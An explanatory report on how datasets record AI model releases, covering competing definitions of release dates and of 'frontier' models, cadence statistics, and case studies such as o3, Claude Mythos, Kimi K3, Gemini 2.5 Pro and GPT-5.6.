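# Datasets of AI model releases and the definition of a frontier release

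## What counts as a release, and what "frontier" can mean

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks language models, counted four frontier launches by AI companies between 8 and 16 July 2026 in its note *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). No model took the lead in those days on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research institute Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks.

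Both statements are correct, because Artificial Analysis counted new models that came close to the best one, while the lead on Epoch AI's index changes only when a model beats the best one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had held that lead since 9 June. Most claims about how fast AI companies release models, or whether their releases cluster, have the same difficulty because they rely on lists of release events. A release event is a dated change in who can read about, use or download a model. Whoever compiles such a list has to decide which changes to record and which models matter enough to include.

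People count releases partly to judge competitive pressure. After Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models in one week of September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, according to IT之家's Chinese summary of the interview, *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Others want to know the speed of technical progress, which is a different quantity. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That figure comes from thirteen record-setting models, so it would not change if companies released twice as many models below the record.

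The time between releases also limits how long outside testers or a government can examine a model before its successor arrives. In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that this plan could slow the race in practice, and described the frontier on 19 August as already "sort of paused". Epoch AI's list has two releases from about a week earlier, xAI's Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August.

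### From announcement to retirement

A model usually becomes public gradually. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code. One model can move through several of these levels, and each move is a release event with its own date.

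The announcement date is the day the developer first publicly describes a named model, whether or not anyone outside can use it. Outside access does not always follow. When Solaiman wrote, Google had described its image generator Imagen and DeepMind had described its language model Gopher, but neither company had given outsiders access. A research paper or a system card (the developer's document on a model's tests and risks) often appears on the announcement date, but can come earlier or later.

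Next, the developer may limit access to users it chooses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 7 August 2026 the company opened two access tiers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, to approved defenders only. Government review can also happen at this stage. The newsletter codingwithroby counted five frontier launches in sixteen days that summer, and reported that a voluntary security review, set up by an executive order of 2 June, had affected two of them.

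Most people first use a model in a consumer app such as ChatGPT. The API date is the day outside programmers can first call the model through the developer's programming interface (API). It may be the same day as the app release or much later. OpenAI took seven months to add API access to its image generator DALL·E 2. The weights date is the day anyone can first download the model's trained parameters. Developers cannot recall the weights after that, and they do not always choose the date. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after twelve days.

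Many developers first release a preview, which is a provisional public version, and only later reach general availability, when they declare the model finished and supported. Google calls finished versions "stable" and promises at least two weeks' notice before it withdraws a preview. A preview may never become stable. By July 2026, Google had shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and its model list included no stable version. A tracker that counted only stable versions would therefore omit Gemini 3 Pro, which had set a record on Epoch AI's index in November 2025.

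Developers also update models after release. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its technical name. A point release is an update that the developer sells under the same name or a slightly higher version number. Google also offers names ending in "latest", which always point to the newest version, so a program that uses one can start getting a different model even if the programmer changes nothing.

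The last stage of a model's life is retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides that life into active, legacy, deprecated and retired stages, while OpenAI uses active, deprecated and shutdown. At both companies, a deprecated model still works, but the developer has announced its retirement. Retirement changes who can use a model, as a launch does, but people who count releases normally leave it out.

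The order in which a model's paper, API and weights come out depends on both choice and accident. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described an ideal sequence in which the paper comes first, then an API or a test page, and the weights only once people understand the model's safety better. OpenAI took other approaches, releasing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and then offering GPT-3 through an API.

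Even a correct release date may be a poor guide to use. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which also depends on whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use it. A very large model can be downloaded from the day its weights are released, but few people own a machine that can run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore wants release records to include four milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, release of weights, and deployment by a particular group of users. The fourth is the hardest to observe because no developer publishes it.

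### Tables of models and tables of events

Suppose a company announces a model on 1 March, opens the API on 10 March and publishes the weights on 1 April. A table of models gives it one row and one date, while a table of events gives it three rows. Both tables are correct, but someone who counts rows will find one release in the first and three in the second.

Epoch AI's table of models lists each model under a unique name with a single date, which may be the date of publication, announcement or release. A separate column records whether the public can download the model, call it through an API or only use it in a product, but that column has no dates, so the table does not show when access widened. Google's table of its own cloud models includes a second date in each row, the retirement date.

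OpenAI's *Changelog* is close to a table of events, with a dated entry for each change. Most of the work in turning it into a dataset of releases is deciding which entries count. In the first week of November 2026, it listed two new image models, a cybersecurity model, and outbound telephone calls for an existing voice model. Hardly anyone would call the last a model release, but it appears in the same list and format as the others.

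Anyone who builds a table of models needs a rule for choosing each model's release date, but few people write theirs down. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses the earliest release date that anyone can publicly verify and does not change it for later revisions. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) takes the announcement date from each company's own web page where there is one. Both rules give 1 March for the invented model above, but they give different dates when a company quietly uploads weights a few days before announcing them. The announcement date suits a study of how markets react to news, but it is a poor choice for measuring how long outsiders had to test a model, because they can start testing as soon as they have access.

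### Four rules for "frontier"

A list of every model would run to thousands of rows, so most counts cover only "frontier" models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of the word. Some definitions turn on capability relative to the best models, some add danger to public safety, some use training computation (as a few laws do), and some critics dismiss the term as hype. For deciding which releases go on a list, four rules cover nearly everything in use:

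- **Compute rule:** a model is frontier if its training used enough computation, either by rank at release or by a fixed threshold.
- **Record rule:** a model is frontier only if it beats every earlier model on a chosen measure.
- **Band rule:** a model is frontier if it scores within a set distance of the best model so far.
- **Flagship rule:** a model is frontier if it is the top model of a company on a chosen list.

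An invented example shows how these definitions can classify the same models differently. The best existing model scores 60 on a test. Three companies then release five models, in the order below. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the band is three points wide, and the list of companies contains North and South but not East.

| Model | Company | Training operations | Score | Compute | Record | Band | Flagship |
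|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North, top model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 64 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | North, cheaper model | 4 × 10²⁵ | 62 | no | no | yes | no |
| C | South, top model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 58 | yes | no | no | yes |
| D | East, top model | 6 × 10²⁵ | 66 | no | yes | yes | no |
| E | East, second model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 65 | yes | no | yes | no |

Only model A passes every rule. The band rule includes four models and the compute rule includes three. The record and flagship rules include two each, but A is the only model they share, so two trackers can report the same total while counting different models.

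A developer can apply the compute rule before the model exists, which is an advantage. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as the top ten by training computation at release, and a November 2026 version of the documentation says top five. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also considers thresholds that move with the largest model to date. In the example, a threshold at about a third of A's computation (half an order of magnitude below it) includes A, C and E, and a threshold at a tenth (a full order of magnitude) also includes D. But computation has become a worse guide to ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering now matter more than before, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training computation alone.

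Under the record rule, which releases count depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, fell 0.9 points short of the ECI record, but two weeks later it was in first place on the Intelligence Index, the composite benchmark score that Artificial Analysis (2026) uses to rank language models. The 0.9-point gap is also much smaller than the uncertainty, since the 90% interval around each of the two ECI scores is about six points wide. Records can also change later, because Epoch AI refits all scores together as new results arrive, and it gives no general score to a model with fewer than four benchmark results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict version of the rule that counts the dates on which a company's own best score strictly rose, so a company can set a record while trailing its competitors.

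Every record also falls inside the band, so on the same measure the band rule can never give a lower count than the record rule. How much higher the band count is depends on the width chosen for the band. In July Artificial Analysis drew its line at a score of 50, ten points below the leader. By August the leader's score was 63, so keeping the line at 50 would have widened the band to thirteen points. A band can use time instead of points. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes any general-purpose system whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art, and quotes a similar twelve-month definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

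The flagship rule needs no benchmark, which is probably why it is popular with journalists, but the count depends on which companies are listed. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted 14 flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI between January and 22 September 2026, an average of one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 from ten Chinese companies reduced the average to about six days. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a similar rule, attributing 29 release events to five "frontier providers" and 36 to all other companies. Lists also become outdated. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* left out the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025 because its releases for English-speaking users had been more minor, but in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered the Artificial Analysis ranking in third place.

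### Cadence, gaps and clusters

Cadence is how often releases occur. People usually state it as the number of counted releases per period or the median number of days between one counted release and the next.

Suppose one company releases models on 1 March, 31 March and 30 April, and another on 3 March, 2 April and 2 May. Each company's releases are 30 days apart. If the six releases are pooled into one sequence, the gaps are 2, 28, 2, 28 and 2 days, with a median of 2 days and a mean of 12.4. A journalist could truthfully write that a new model appears every 2 days, every 12 days or every 30 days, even though neither company has sped up.

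Same-day families, in which a company releases several sizes or tiers of a model together, distort the figures further. If the 1 March release came in three sizes and the compiler counts each one, the sequence gains two gaps of zero days and the mean gap drops to 8.9 days.

Random timing produces some bunching, so releases are clustered only if they bunch together more than they would by chance. If releases fell at random at a steady average rate, the median gap would be about 0.69 times the mean, or 8.6 days for the six pooled releases. The actual median is 2 days, so the series looks clustered, although five gaps are too few to settle it. Clustering also wouldn't prove that the companies were reacting to each other, since these two just keep monthly schedules that started two days apart. Real companies can also release at similar times because they share a calendar. Altman attributed part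 of the September 2026 rush to everyone being back from their summer holidays.

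## Models with several release dates: o3, GPT-5 Pro, Grok 3, Kimi K3 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI announced its o3 model 59 days before xAI announced Grok 3. But Grok 3 became available to the public 58 days before o3, and was available through an API a week before o3. The order of the two releases and the gap between them therefore depend on which date a dataset uses.

### o3: announced in December, usable in April

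OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, the last day of a twelve-day series of announcements. It described o3 as a "reasoning model", trained to reason for longer before answering. Its page for the event labels that day "o3 preview & call for safety researchers". OpenAI published test scores the same day and said it planned to deploy the model early the next year. LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024) reproduces posts in which OpenAI attributes the scores to "an early version" of o3.

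Early access to o3 for safety testing was narrow, though it could be argued that it already counted as a release. Simon Willison, a software developer who live-blogged the announcement, noted that o3 would be open for "public safety testing" from that day, and took this to mean some public access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply by 10 January 2025. The form asked for their research focus, past papers, code and testing plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed only safety research and barred researchers from sharing their access. It is unclear when the first researchers got access, because the January date was only the deadline for applications.

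OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the date given in its launch post (OpenAI, 2025), in its *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT and in its changelog for the API. *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini* lists the first users as "qualified" developers and subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Team plans, with Enterprise customers to follow.

The two dates are 117 days apart. Rivals could read o3's scores and respond to them from December, but most outsiders could not check them until April. Dating o3 to December also treats the early version and the April version as one model, and OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether they are. OpenAI announced a smaller model, o3-mini, at the same time and launched it 42 days later, on 31 January. An announcement date is therefore a poor predictor of a model's release date, even for two models that a company announces together.

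### GPT-5 Pro and Grok 3: apps first, API later

GPT-5 Pro is a version of GPT-5 that spends more computation on each answer. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in its API on 7 August 2025. The Pro version was then available only in ChatGPT, where Pro and Team subscribers could choose "GPT-5 Thinking Pro". OpenAI's release notes entry for this option is undated and mentions a slow rollout, so the 7 August date for ChatGPT is an inference from the API changelog.

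OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro to programmers 60 days later, on 6 October, at its developer conference. Willison (2025) tried it and wrote about it the same day in *GPT-5 pro*. Both date columns in Epoch AI's database give 7 October, although the technical name in the same row ends in 2025-10-06. The one-day error hardly matters, but the missing August date matters more, because moving the model by two months changes the gaps between it and the releases before and after it. The ChatGPT and API versions had different names, though, and may not have been identical.

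The delay between OpenAI's app and API releases varies by model, so someone compiling a dataset can't use one date to infer the other. OpenAI released o3-pro in ChatGPT and the API on the same day, 10 June 2025. Its coding model GPT-5-Codex reached OpenAI's own coding tools on 15 September and the API eight days later. GPT-4.1 reached the API first, on 14 April 2025, and ChatGPT on 14 May.

xAI also put Grok 3 in its own apps before it opened the API. The dates come from Epoch AI, not from xAI: 17 February 2025 for publication, and 9 April for the version with the technical name grok-3-beta. That is a delay of 51 days. In a separate table of capability scores, which has only one date per model, Epoch AI uses 9 April. Anyone who sorts that table by date will find Grok 3 more than six weeks after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 24 February, although xAI had published Grok 3 a week before it.

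### Kimi K3: eleven days from launch to weights

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced the company's largest model as available "today" on its website, in its apps and through its API. Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July. The post gives no launch date, but one footnote describes some scores as current on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI lists 16 July as the release date, while Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* gives 17 July. Time zones may explain the disagreement, because Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in July and a launch there on the morning of the 17th would have fallen on the 16th in New York.

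Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. New customers therefore lost one way to use the model before Moonshot released the weights.

Kimi K3's download page went up before its weights did. On Hugging Face, where many developers publish weights, the page *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a countdown with almost two days left and 230 people waiting. A program that logged the creation of model pages would have recorded the weights too early. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the files appeared on 27 July, 11 days after launch, and took up 1.56 terabytes. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, confirms the date and adds that a technical report was released with the weights.

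That day Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Moonshot kept some legal control over the copies through its licence, which requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement if their group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months.

### Claude Mythos: access by invitation

Anthropic's Mythos line is the hardest of the five to date, because Anthropic chose who could use it and changed the group several times.

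The earliest candidate release date for Claude Mythos is 26 March 2026, when a draft blog post about the model leaked. That date comes from a vendor's blog post, AI/ML API's *Claude Mythos*, which is weak evidence for an exact day. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it would give Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix security flaws in important software. It named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. It did not plan to make the model generally available.

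Many of those partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by then, starting before Anthropic announced it. The public learned of o3, by contrast, well before most outsiders could use it. A compiler who assumes that the announcement always comes first will therefore date the start of outside use of Mythos Preview too late.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June, it released two models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Claude Fable 5 was released to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. If someone asks Fable 5 about certain subjects,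 such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions.

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic shut them off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June. *Fable's return and fallout* says it went to "select government organizations", while Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the recipients more broadly as "a set of US organizations". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. By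 October, security professionals could apply for one of three access tiers, which included a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before the public could use Fable 5, or 75 days if the count starts with the leak. Both figures depend on treating Fable 5 as the public form of Mythos. That is reasonable for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. It is less reasonable for Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic did not plan to offer to the public and that has no public release date of its own.

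### One table for all five

A table of events can record all of a model's release dates without requiring a choice between them. Each row records one event for one version of a model. Dates are written in the order year, month, day so that a computer can sort them. The precision field shows how exactly the date is known, and the time zone matters when a launch falls near midnight. The access field distinguishes a release to fifty invited companies from a release to the general public. The last field gives the source of the date.

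| Model | Version | Event | Date | Precision | Time zone | Who had access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | early version | announcement | 2024-12-20 | day | not given | researchers could apply | LatestLY |
| o3 | o3-2025-04-16 | app | 2025-04-16 | day | not given | Plus, Pro and Team subscribers | OpenAI |
| o3 | o3-2025-04-16 | API | 2025-04-16 | day | not given | qualified developers | OpenAI |
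| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 Thinking Pro | announcement | 2025-08-07 | inferred | not given | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 Thinking Pro | app | 2025-08-07 | inferred | not given | Pro and Team subscribers | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 Pro | gpt-5-pro-2025-10-06 | API | 2025-10-06 | day | not given | developers | OpenAI |
| Grok 3 | first version | announcement | 2025-02-17 | day, second-hand | not given | – | Epoch AI |
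| Grok 3 | first version | app | 2025-02-17 | inferred | not given | users of xAI's apps | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | grok-3-beta | API | 2025-04-09 | day, second-hand | not given | developers | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 | launch version | announcement | 2026-07-16 | within a day | unclear | – | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 | launch version | app | 2026-07-16 | within a day | unclear | public | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 | launch version | API | 2026-07-16 | within a day | unclear | developers | Epoch AI |
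| Kimi K3 | open weights | weights | 2026-07-27 | day | not given | anyone | Willison |
| Mythos | Mythos Preview | restricted use | 2026-03 | approximate | not given | some partners | Anthropic |
| Mythos | Mythos Preview | announcement | 2026-04-07 | day | not given | about 50 partners | Anthropic |
| Mythos | Mythos Preview | wider restricted use | 2026-06-02 | day | not given | about 150 more organisations | Anthropic |
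| Mythos | Mythos 5 | restricted use | 2026-06-09 | day | not given | existing partners | Anthropic |
| Mythos | Fable 5 | app | 2026-06-09 | by 13:00 | US Eastern | public | Nolan |
| Mythos | Fable 5 | API | 2026-06-09 | day | not given | developers | Anthropic |
| Mythos | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | suspension | 2026-06-12 | day | not given | nobody | Anthropic |
| Mythos | Mythos 5 | partial return | 2026-06-26 | day | not given | selected US organisations | Constellation Research |
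| Mythos | Fable 5 | return | 2026-07-01 | planned day | not given | public | Engadget |

To list the announcement dates, someone could run this query:

`SELECT model, MIN(date) FROM events WHERE event = 'announcement' GROUP BY model`

The query selects only the announcement rows and returns the earliest date for each model. Replacing `announcement` with `API` returns API dates, `app` returns the dates of first public use, and `weights` returns a single row, for Kimi K3. The next table shows the four results side by side, with the number of days between the earliest and latest date in each row.

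| Model | Announcement | First public use | API | Weights | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | – | 117 |
| Grok 3 | 17 Feb 2025 | 17 Feb 2025 | 9 Apr 2025 | – | 51 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 6 Oct 2025 | – | 60 |
| Mythos | 7 Apr 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 (Fable 5) | 9 Jun 2026 (Fable 5) | – | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 16 Jul 2026 | 16 Jul 2026 | 27 Jul 2026 | 11 |

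The announcement column shows when rivals learned of a model, unless they learned of it earlier from a leak. The API column is the best guide to when independent testers in general could run large tests, but it leaves out invited testers. For Mythos, including invited users would make the API date about two months earlier, because Anthropic let its partners call Mythos Preview through its own API and three cloud services. The weights column gives the day the developer lost control over copies of the model.

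### Defining "released" for a bet

Developers use the word "release" loosely. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as an "unreleased frontier model". By June only the number of partners had changed, but Anthropic wrote that it had released the model in April through Project Glasswing. On the day of the April announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic "didn't release" the model.

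Forecasting markets have to define "release" in advance because people bet money on the answer. A contract might require that the general public can use the model. Under its wording, an open beta or an open waitlist that admits people on a rolling basis would meet this requirement, but a closed beta or any other private access would not.

Under that rule, o3 came out in April 2025. The December call for researchers was for a closed test, not an open waitlist, because it had a deadline and OpenAI chose among the applicants. Mythos Preview would not count, even with 200 organisations using it. Fable 5 would count from 9 June, and its suspension three days later would not change that, since the question is whether a release happened by a deadline. GPT-5 would count from the start of its slow rollout in August.

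The rule is clear about invitations, but other disputes are still possible. If a bet on Kimi K3 had ended at midnight on 16 July, the result could have depended on which time zone the contract used. A question about "GPT-5" also leaves open whether GPT-5 Pro needs its own date. Bettors only need to know whether a model was released by the deadline, but people compiling a dataset must find the release day and decide which versions to list.

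### Should first public use be the default?

A table with one date per model needs a default, and the case for using the date of first public use is fairly strong. That date is close to what most people mean by "released", and outsiders can check it by trying the product. Using it also keeps announcements that take a company little effort from affecting the count. For example, OpenAI could publish scores for an early o3 in December without being ready to serve customers. Models without an API also have a date of first public use. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta of April 2026 as available only in xAI's own products, so a table of API dates would leave it out.

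It is not always clear when a release counts as public. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.5 only to ChatGPT users on its Pro plan, and it gave o3 to individual subscribers before Enterprise customers. Someone compiling a dataset can treat a model as public once it is available on any plan that an ordinary person can buy. That rule would date GPT-5 Pro's release to August and exclude Mythos Preview.

A more practical objection is that companies often document app releases badly. OpenAI's ChatGPT entry for GPT-5 has no date, Moonshot's post gives only "today", and the app date for Grok 3 is inferred from another organisation's table. API dates tend to be easier to establish, because OpenAI keeps a dated log and often puts the date in the model's technical name. This is a good reason to record how precise each date is, but a weak reason to prefer API dates, since the one for GPT-5 Pro is two months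 after the model's release in ChatGPT.

The API date is the better choice for research on testing, because testers need to run many questions on a fixed version and an app can change while they are testing. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers in ChatGPT. It also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. Tests of that setting in the app in late January would have reflected this mistake.

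The most serious objection to dating models by first public use is that the date comes too late for questions about competition and danger. If a rival hurried its own model after seeing o3's scores in December, a table of these dates could make it appear to have moved before o3 existed. The problem is worse for restricted models, which can have large effects before the public has any access. According to Anthropic, the Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June 2026. A table that began with Fable 5 on 9 June would leave out the period when they found those flaws.

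The date of first public use is a sensible default for counting product launches, as long as the compiler records restricted access in separate rows. A study of how companies react to each other should use the announcement date instead. A study of misuse should start from the first outside access of any kind, even if that date is only known approximately. For Mythos Preview, the best available date is "several weeks" before the announcement.

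## When an update counts as a new release: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.6

Google's API release notes list five releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro between 25 March and 17 June 2025 (Google, 2026). A dataset could reasonably count them as one, three, four or five releases. The compiler has to decide whether an updated model gets its own row before applying any rule about dates.

Companies name updates differently. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, it kept the product name and put a new date in the technical name. Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 with a new version that it sold under the same name. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three separately named models on the same day.

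### Gemini 2.5 Pro: an update with a lower score

| Date in 2025 | Technical name | Status | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 | experimental, free | 144.63 |
| 4 April | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | preview, paid | same row as March |
| 6 May | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | preview | 143.04 |
| 5 June | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05 | preview | 145.84 |
| 17 June | gemini-2.5-pro | stable | no row of its own |

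The March and April model names contain the same date, so Google probably offered the same model twice, first free and then with billing. Epoch AI has one row for both and dates it 31 March, which is not the date of either release.

The May version scored 1.6 points below the March one. The 90% intervals are 142.6 to 147.3 for March and 139.6 to 145.8 for May, so the drop could be noise. If the errors in the two scores are roughly normal and independent, there is about a 75% chance that the May version was weaker overall. Google described it as better at code and at function calling (using outside software through structured requests), which could be true even if its average across many benchmarks fell.

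Android Central's *Google upgrades Gemini 2.5 Pro preview model, with a stable release coming* called Google's June release an "upgraded preview" of the May model. The June version scored 2.8 points above the May version but only 1.2 above the March one. More than half of the June gain therefore made up for the apparent drop in May, which readers would miss if they compared each version only with the one before it.

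Other models have also had updates that scored lower. On Epoch AI's index, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is 4.3 points below the March 2023 original, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash is 1.8 points below the May version. A count of launches should include these updates, though they are poor evidence of progress.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: a new model under the old name

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and replaced it with a much better version on 22 October. Willison (2025) recalls that developers began calling the new version "3.6" because Anthropic hadn't given it a new name. Anthropic called its next version Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so there has never been an official 3.6.

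Epoch AI lists the two versions separately, with scores of 130.0 and 134.3. The 4.3-point gain is larger than any step between the numbered versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The interval for the October version starts at 129.9, so it barely includes the older version's score.

An update like this is easy to miss. Willison (2024) tags blog posts about new models as releases, and the tag has no entry between 16 October and 2 November 2024. It has one on 4 November for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model with a new name, which scored almost seven points below the new Sonnet. That autumn it also has entries for two Gemini updates with new technical names, gemini-1.5-pro-002 and gemini-exp-1121. The tag is a personal index that Willison never offered as a dataset, but many release lists start from blog posts and news reports like these.

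### GPT-5.6: three models on one day

OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, and made it generally available on 9 July. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number now identifies a model's generation, while the names Sol, Terra and Luna identify tiers that can "advance on their own cadence".

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper model that competes with GPT-5.5, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. On Epoch AI's index, Sol is 2.4 points above GPT-5.5, Terra is almost level with it, and Luna is 2.5 points below. Whether Luna improved on GPT-5.5 depends on the test. It also scores lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (51.2 against 54.8), but higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks (50.3% against 46.9%).

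It makes more sense to record Sol Ultra as a setting of Sol than as a fourth release, because the underlying model is the same. Ultra runs several copies of Sol in parallel, four by default. There is a case for counting it separately, since OpenAI reports separate results for it and it had the highest score on BrowseComp, a test of web research.

### Counting the three cases

The table counts the releases in each case under five possible rules, starting with the first version. For GPT-5.6 it starts at general availability. (Regulators use tests of their own to decide when a modified model is a new one.)

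| What counts as a release | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each model name | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| each version number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| each snapshot | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| each snapshot, but same-day families once | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| each version at least 2 ECI points above the company's last counted version | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The count of Gemini 2.5 Pro snapshots includes the stable version as a new one. The count drops to three if the stable version was the 5 June preview with its provisional label removed, and rises to five if every technical name is counted.

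Counting a family of models released on the same day as one release works well for GPT-5.6, but it makes the count depend on how a company schedules its launches. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini and nano on the same day as GPT-5, but released GPT-5.4 mini and nano twelve days after GPT-5.4, so the GPT-5 family counts as one release and the GPT-5.4 family as two. The rule can also merge models that a compiler might want to count separately, such as the stable versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the preview of Flash-Lite, all of which Google released on 17 June 2025.

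GPT-5.6 has a zero in the last row, although OpenAI presented it as a new generation, because GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7 to Sol's 161.1. GPT-5.5 Pro is a more expensive version of GPT-5.5 from April, and if the compiler leaves Pro versions out, Sol counts as a release. The two-point threshold is also smaller than the uncertainty in most of the scores, so borderline cases could easily change when Epoch AI updates its index.

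### Version-number inflation

A company that starts giving new version numbers to smaller updates will appear to release models faster, even if its models improve no faster. Suppose a company updates its model every month for two years, and each update adds one ECI point. In the first year all the updates share one version number, and in the second each update gets a new one. Counting version numbers gives one release in the first year and twelve in the second, while counting snapshots gives twelve in both years.

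With a threshold of two points, there are six releases a year if the compiler measures each gain from the last version counted. If the compiler measures from the previous month's version instead, no update passes the threshold, although the model has gained 24 points by the end.

OpenAI's recent numbering is a test case for deciding when an update counts as a new release. The table below lists one model for each number, with Epoch AI's dates and scores up to GPT-5.6.

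| Version | Date | Days since previous | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | 150.00 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | 149.63 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | 153.31 | +3.68 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | 156.22 | +2.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | 156.49 | +0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 158.67 | +2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | 161.06 | +2.39 |
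| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | – | – |

The date for GPT-6 Astra falls before most customers could use the model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), only organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme had access at first, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow "in the coming days".

In 2024, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-4o under the same name, in May, August and November. Counting version numbers gives one release for those three versions, but seven for GPT-5 through GPT-5.6. The apparent acceleration is partly a change in naming, but the later updates also brought larger gains. The second and third versions of GPT-4o each gained about 0.3 points, while the six steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 gained an average of 1.8 points.

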